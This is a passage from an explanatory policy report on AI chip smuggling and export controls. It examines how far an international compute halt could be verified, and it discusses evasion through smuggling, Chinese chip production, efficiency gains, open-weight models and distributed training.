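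Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the diverted compute in Epoch AI's list. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company. They explicitly allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The count does not show where the rest went, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China. A much smaller case, involving 1,776 H100s, ended in a plea deal.

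Trade statistics provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling, though the gap is not proof of it.

### What changes when both sides stop

An embargo tries to keep a rival behind, whereas a compute halt has to keep everyone below a limit. In Epoch AI's central estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled. That is only about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, so the embargo may still have preserved most of America's lead. But a halt with the same amount of smuggling could fail, because those chips are enough for six clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, each able to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days.

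A halt would also have to cover China's chip factories, because China might remain far behind in the AI race and still have more than enough chips to break the agreement. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 to provide less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia's. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its share could be only about 1 per cent in 2028, but that would still be about a million H100-equivalents a year. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

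The embargo gives China a reason to build those factories. Before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. A halt on new chips could cause a similar rush if negotiators announced it long before it began.

China's cooperation would make smuggling harder. Epoch AI notes that selling smuggled AI chips is not illegal inside China, so sellers can advertise them. If China joined a halt, it could prosecute the sellers and report missing chips. However, a government that decided to cheat could hide chips far better than a private smuggler could.

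Suppliers would lose more from a mutual halt than from the embargo, because a worldwide halt would leave them no other customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that November's rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips.

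### What a chip count would miss

Better training methods weaken any fixed limit on compute. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, after 4.2 years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. The same gain would take 6.6 years if methods improved twofold each year, and 2.9 years if they improved fivefold. A halt might slow this progress by limiting the experiments that researchers can run, but nobody knows by how much.

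Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the limit regularly, and lower it when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. They point out that the European Commission can update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval, which is faster than reaching the consensus the MIRI draft requires. Ideas cross borders more easily than chips, so a limit on research would need the participation of countries that neither make chips nor host large data centres.

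Counting chips by arithmetic speed can understate growth in what they can do. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while compute by the usual measure had grown only 2.6 times. The two differ because running agents also depends on memory and connections between chips. A cap on H100-equivalents could therefore allow a large increase in what states can do with existing models.

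Open-weight models, which anyone can download, let a cheat skip much of the original training. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit on further training in about ten weeks at full rated speed. Developers cannot recall models that people have already copied, so members could stop only new releases. Doing so would require at least the United States and China, since Chinese companies often publish their models.

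Training can also be spread across many sites. A state could link 625 clusters of 16 H100s. Each cluster would be small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft, and its chips would use only about 11 kilowatts. The 10,000 chips could together complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in four months at full speed, or in eight months if slow connections halved their efficiency. Even a complete register of the chips and their owners would not show that the clusters were working together.

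It is uncertain how much efficiency data centres lose when they share work over long distances. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post, reports a claim that a Chinese network connecting 40 cities achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. The claim needs independent confirmation, and a network built for the purpose would probably perform better than hidden clusters on ordinary connections. The American rule on remote access already counts linked data centres together if they share computing work. Inspectors applying the same test in a halt would need to see the traffic between sites as well as the chips inside them.
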